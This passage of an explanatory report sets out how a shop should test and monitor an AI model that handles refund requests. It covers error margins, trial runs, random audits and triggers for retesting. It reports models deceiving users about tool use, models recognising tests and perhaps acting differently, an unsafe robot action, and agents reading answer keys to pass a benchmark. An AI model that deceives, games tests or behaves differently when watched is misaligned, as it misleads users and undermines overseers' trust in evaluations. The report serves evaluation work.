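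Running the same cases again doesn't help as much as it seems to. Five trials of each of the 400 requests give 2,000 results, and the usual formula would then give a margin of 1.5 points. But trials of one case tend to succeed or fail together. With n cases and k trials of each, the results are worth about

n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent cases, where ρ is 0 if trials of the same case are no more alike than trials of different cases, and 1 if they always agree. With ρ = 0.7, the 2,000 results are worth about 530 cases, and the margin is 3.0 points. Five times the expense has bought an improvement of 0.4 points, though the repeats were still needed to measure consistency.

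*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a correction for this, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas. The mistake seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical test software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Paraphrases need the same correction, because four wordings of the kettle request are not four independent test cases.

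When the shop compares two models, it should give both the same requests. Suppose a new version of model A gets 356 of the 400 requests right, 3 points more than the old one. If the two had run on different requests, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.6 points, so the shop couldn't tell which version was better. On the same requests, it can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. Say that leaves 20 requests where one version was right and the other wrong, and the new one was right on 16 of them. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

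To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, the shop would need about 1,900 requests for each version if it tested them on different requests. If it tested both versions on the same requests and they differed on 5% of them, it would need only about 430 in total. It would need more if the versions differed more often.

Comparing many models can also make chance differences look real. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still look different at the usual 5% level. The winner's score will be slightly too high, because the shop picked it for a score that was partly luck. This is another reason to keep the held-out cases for a single final test.

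### When live work differs from the test

None of these margins account for a change in the work itself. System A, described at the start of this report, handled 21% of gift-card requests and 99% of the others correctly. It was right 90% of the time when gift cards made up 12% of requests. If a Christmas promotion raised that share to 20%, the system's accuracy would fall to 84% with no change in the model.

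OpenAI has tested how well results on past traffic predict live behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Graders measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts. After the release, they ran the same graders on live traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the live results, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

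When a rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, while the older tests, which used prompts chosen for being difficult, were right 54% of the time.

The forecast rates were less exact, usually within a factor of 2 to 5 of the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change, mostly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

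To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own live traffic in the test set-up. Any remaining difference from its live behaviour had to come from the set-up, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the biggest error from older traffic alone would have been about 2.5-fold. For the refund desk, this suggests putting more effort into copying the order and payment systems accurately than into getting last week's requests. But the ChatGPT traffic changed only gradually between releases, so the result is weak evidence for a shop that is about to add a new country or product line.

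Copying tools is hard when their answers depend on the state of other systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools of a coding agent, then asked another model to tell real sessions from imitated ones. The second model mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only versions of live services. The refund desk could do something similar with saved payment responses and read-only access to the carrier's tracking system.

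The method tests only the next reply, so it can't show how a customer would respond to that reply. It also misses rare events, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear among 1 million.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, made the traditional tests easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 was far less likely to label replies generated from real conversations as tests, doing so at most 2.6 times as often as for real conversations.

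Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that 12 models could also tell tests from real use, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Newer models from each of the big developers did better than older ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test when asked also act on that recognition unprompted. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But the episodes that raised suspicion may have been more obviously dangerous, and the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where it ought to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by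 Knecht and colleagues in which a model's stated suspicion of a test had little effect on its behaviour.

The refund desk has little reason to expect a model that prices kettles to behave better on purpose during a test, but it can easily remove cues that a test is under way. Customers shouldn't be called "Test User", and files shouldn't sit in a folder named "refund_test". Researchers at Princeton found that the file paths in their GAIA set-up contained the benchmark's name. Worse, agents could open a file with the right answers, and some went straight to copies of the answers online. The shop should make sure that the model can't reach the answer key, then compare its test results with its results on real requests.

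### Pass marks and a trial run

The shop writes down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results, because a manager who has already announced the launch will find 88% close enough to 90%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety for moving an agent from a trial to live work. The list could look like this:

| Requirement | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
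| Model and clerks together | At least 90% right, at the lower end of the margin | 200 held-out random cases |
| Severe failures | None | 40 rare and severe cases |
| Repeats | The same decision in all five trials for at least 85% of cases | 200 adjustment cases |
| Paraphrases and new formats | Accuracy falls by at most 3 points | The same 200 cases |
| Silent tool faults | No false success | 50 cases with a fault added |
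| Trial run | At most 8% wrong among accepted decisions | 200 decisions drawn at random |

All of these numbers are choices, and an organization with more at stake would set stricter ones. The list should also name the person who can stop the launch.

During the month-long trial run, model B works alongside the clerks. It receives each request as it arrives and records a decision, but its payment tool moves no money, and the clerks continue to serve the customers. This tests the model on current requests and data, without rebuilding anything from old records.

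The shop mustn't score the model against the clerks' decisions as if they were all correct. Suppose model B decides 8,500 of the month's 10,000 requests and gets 94% right, the clerks get 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on about 85%, and a report that used agreement as the measure of accuracy would make model B look worse than the clerks. In about 800 of the roughly 1,300 disagreements, only the clerk would be wrong. A supervisor should judge a random sample of all the model's decisions, including ones where the clerk agreed, without knowing who decided what.

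In a trial run, customers talk to a clerk, so the shop can't learn how they react to model B. The shop can then run a small live stage in which model B handles a random 5% of requests and may pay refunds only up to $50. Because the requests are chosen at random, the shop can fairly compare these customers' complaints and repeat messages with everyone else's.

### Random audits and reasons to test again

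After the launch, clerks see only the requests that model B escalates, and customers rarely complain about a refund that is too large. Each month, the shop therefore has clerks redo from scratch 200 randomly chosen decisions that the model made alone. At 8 minutes each, this takes about 27 hours and costs $800.

Model B's expected error rate on accepted decisions is about 6%, or 12 errors in a sample of 200. The shop could set its alarm at 19 errors. This would produce a false alarm about once in thirty months, and a single month's audit would detect a doubled error rate nearly nine times in ten. A smaller rise could take several months to detect, and the audit is nearly useless for detecting rare disasters, so the nightly comparison of messages with payment records has to continue.

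One bad month doesn't prove that the model has changed. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single release than between successive releases, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that. At the refund desk, the January returns could also make the rate vary within a single release.

For planned changes, the shop can follow Chatrath and colleagues' rules for what to recalculate, regrade or rerun. Other changes happen without the shop choosing them. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had withdrawn it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A shop in that position would be running a model it had never tested. Running the same 50 cases every week and comparing the decisions with those of earlier weeks gives the shop a chance to notice such a change.

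| What the shop notices | What it does |
|---|---|
| A severe failure | It stops automatic payments of that kind the same day and looks for the cause. |
| 19 or more errors in a monthly audit | It sends more requests to clerks and tests again on new cases. |
| More changed decisions than usual in the weekly 50 | It asks the supplier what changed and treats the model as a new version. |
| A jump in gift-card payments, photos or another feature of the requests | It reweights the old results and draws new cases from current traffic. |
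| Notice of a new format from the carrier or payment company | It runs the new format in the test system before the switch. |

Several of these responses depend on having clerks who can take the work back. If the shop stops automatic payments altogether, clerks must handle another 8,500 requests a month. At 8 minutes each, that takes more than 1,100 hours, the work of about seven full-time clerks. If the shop no longer employs them, it may have to keep the system running even after finding a serious problem in its audit.
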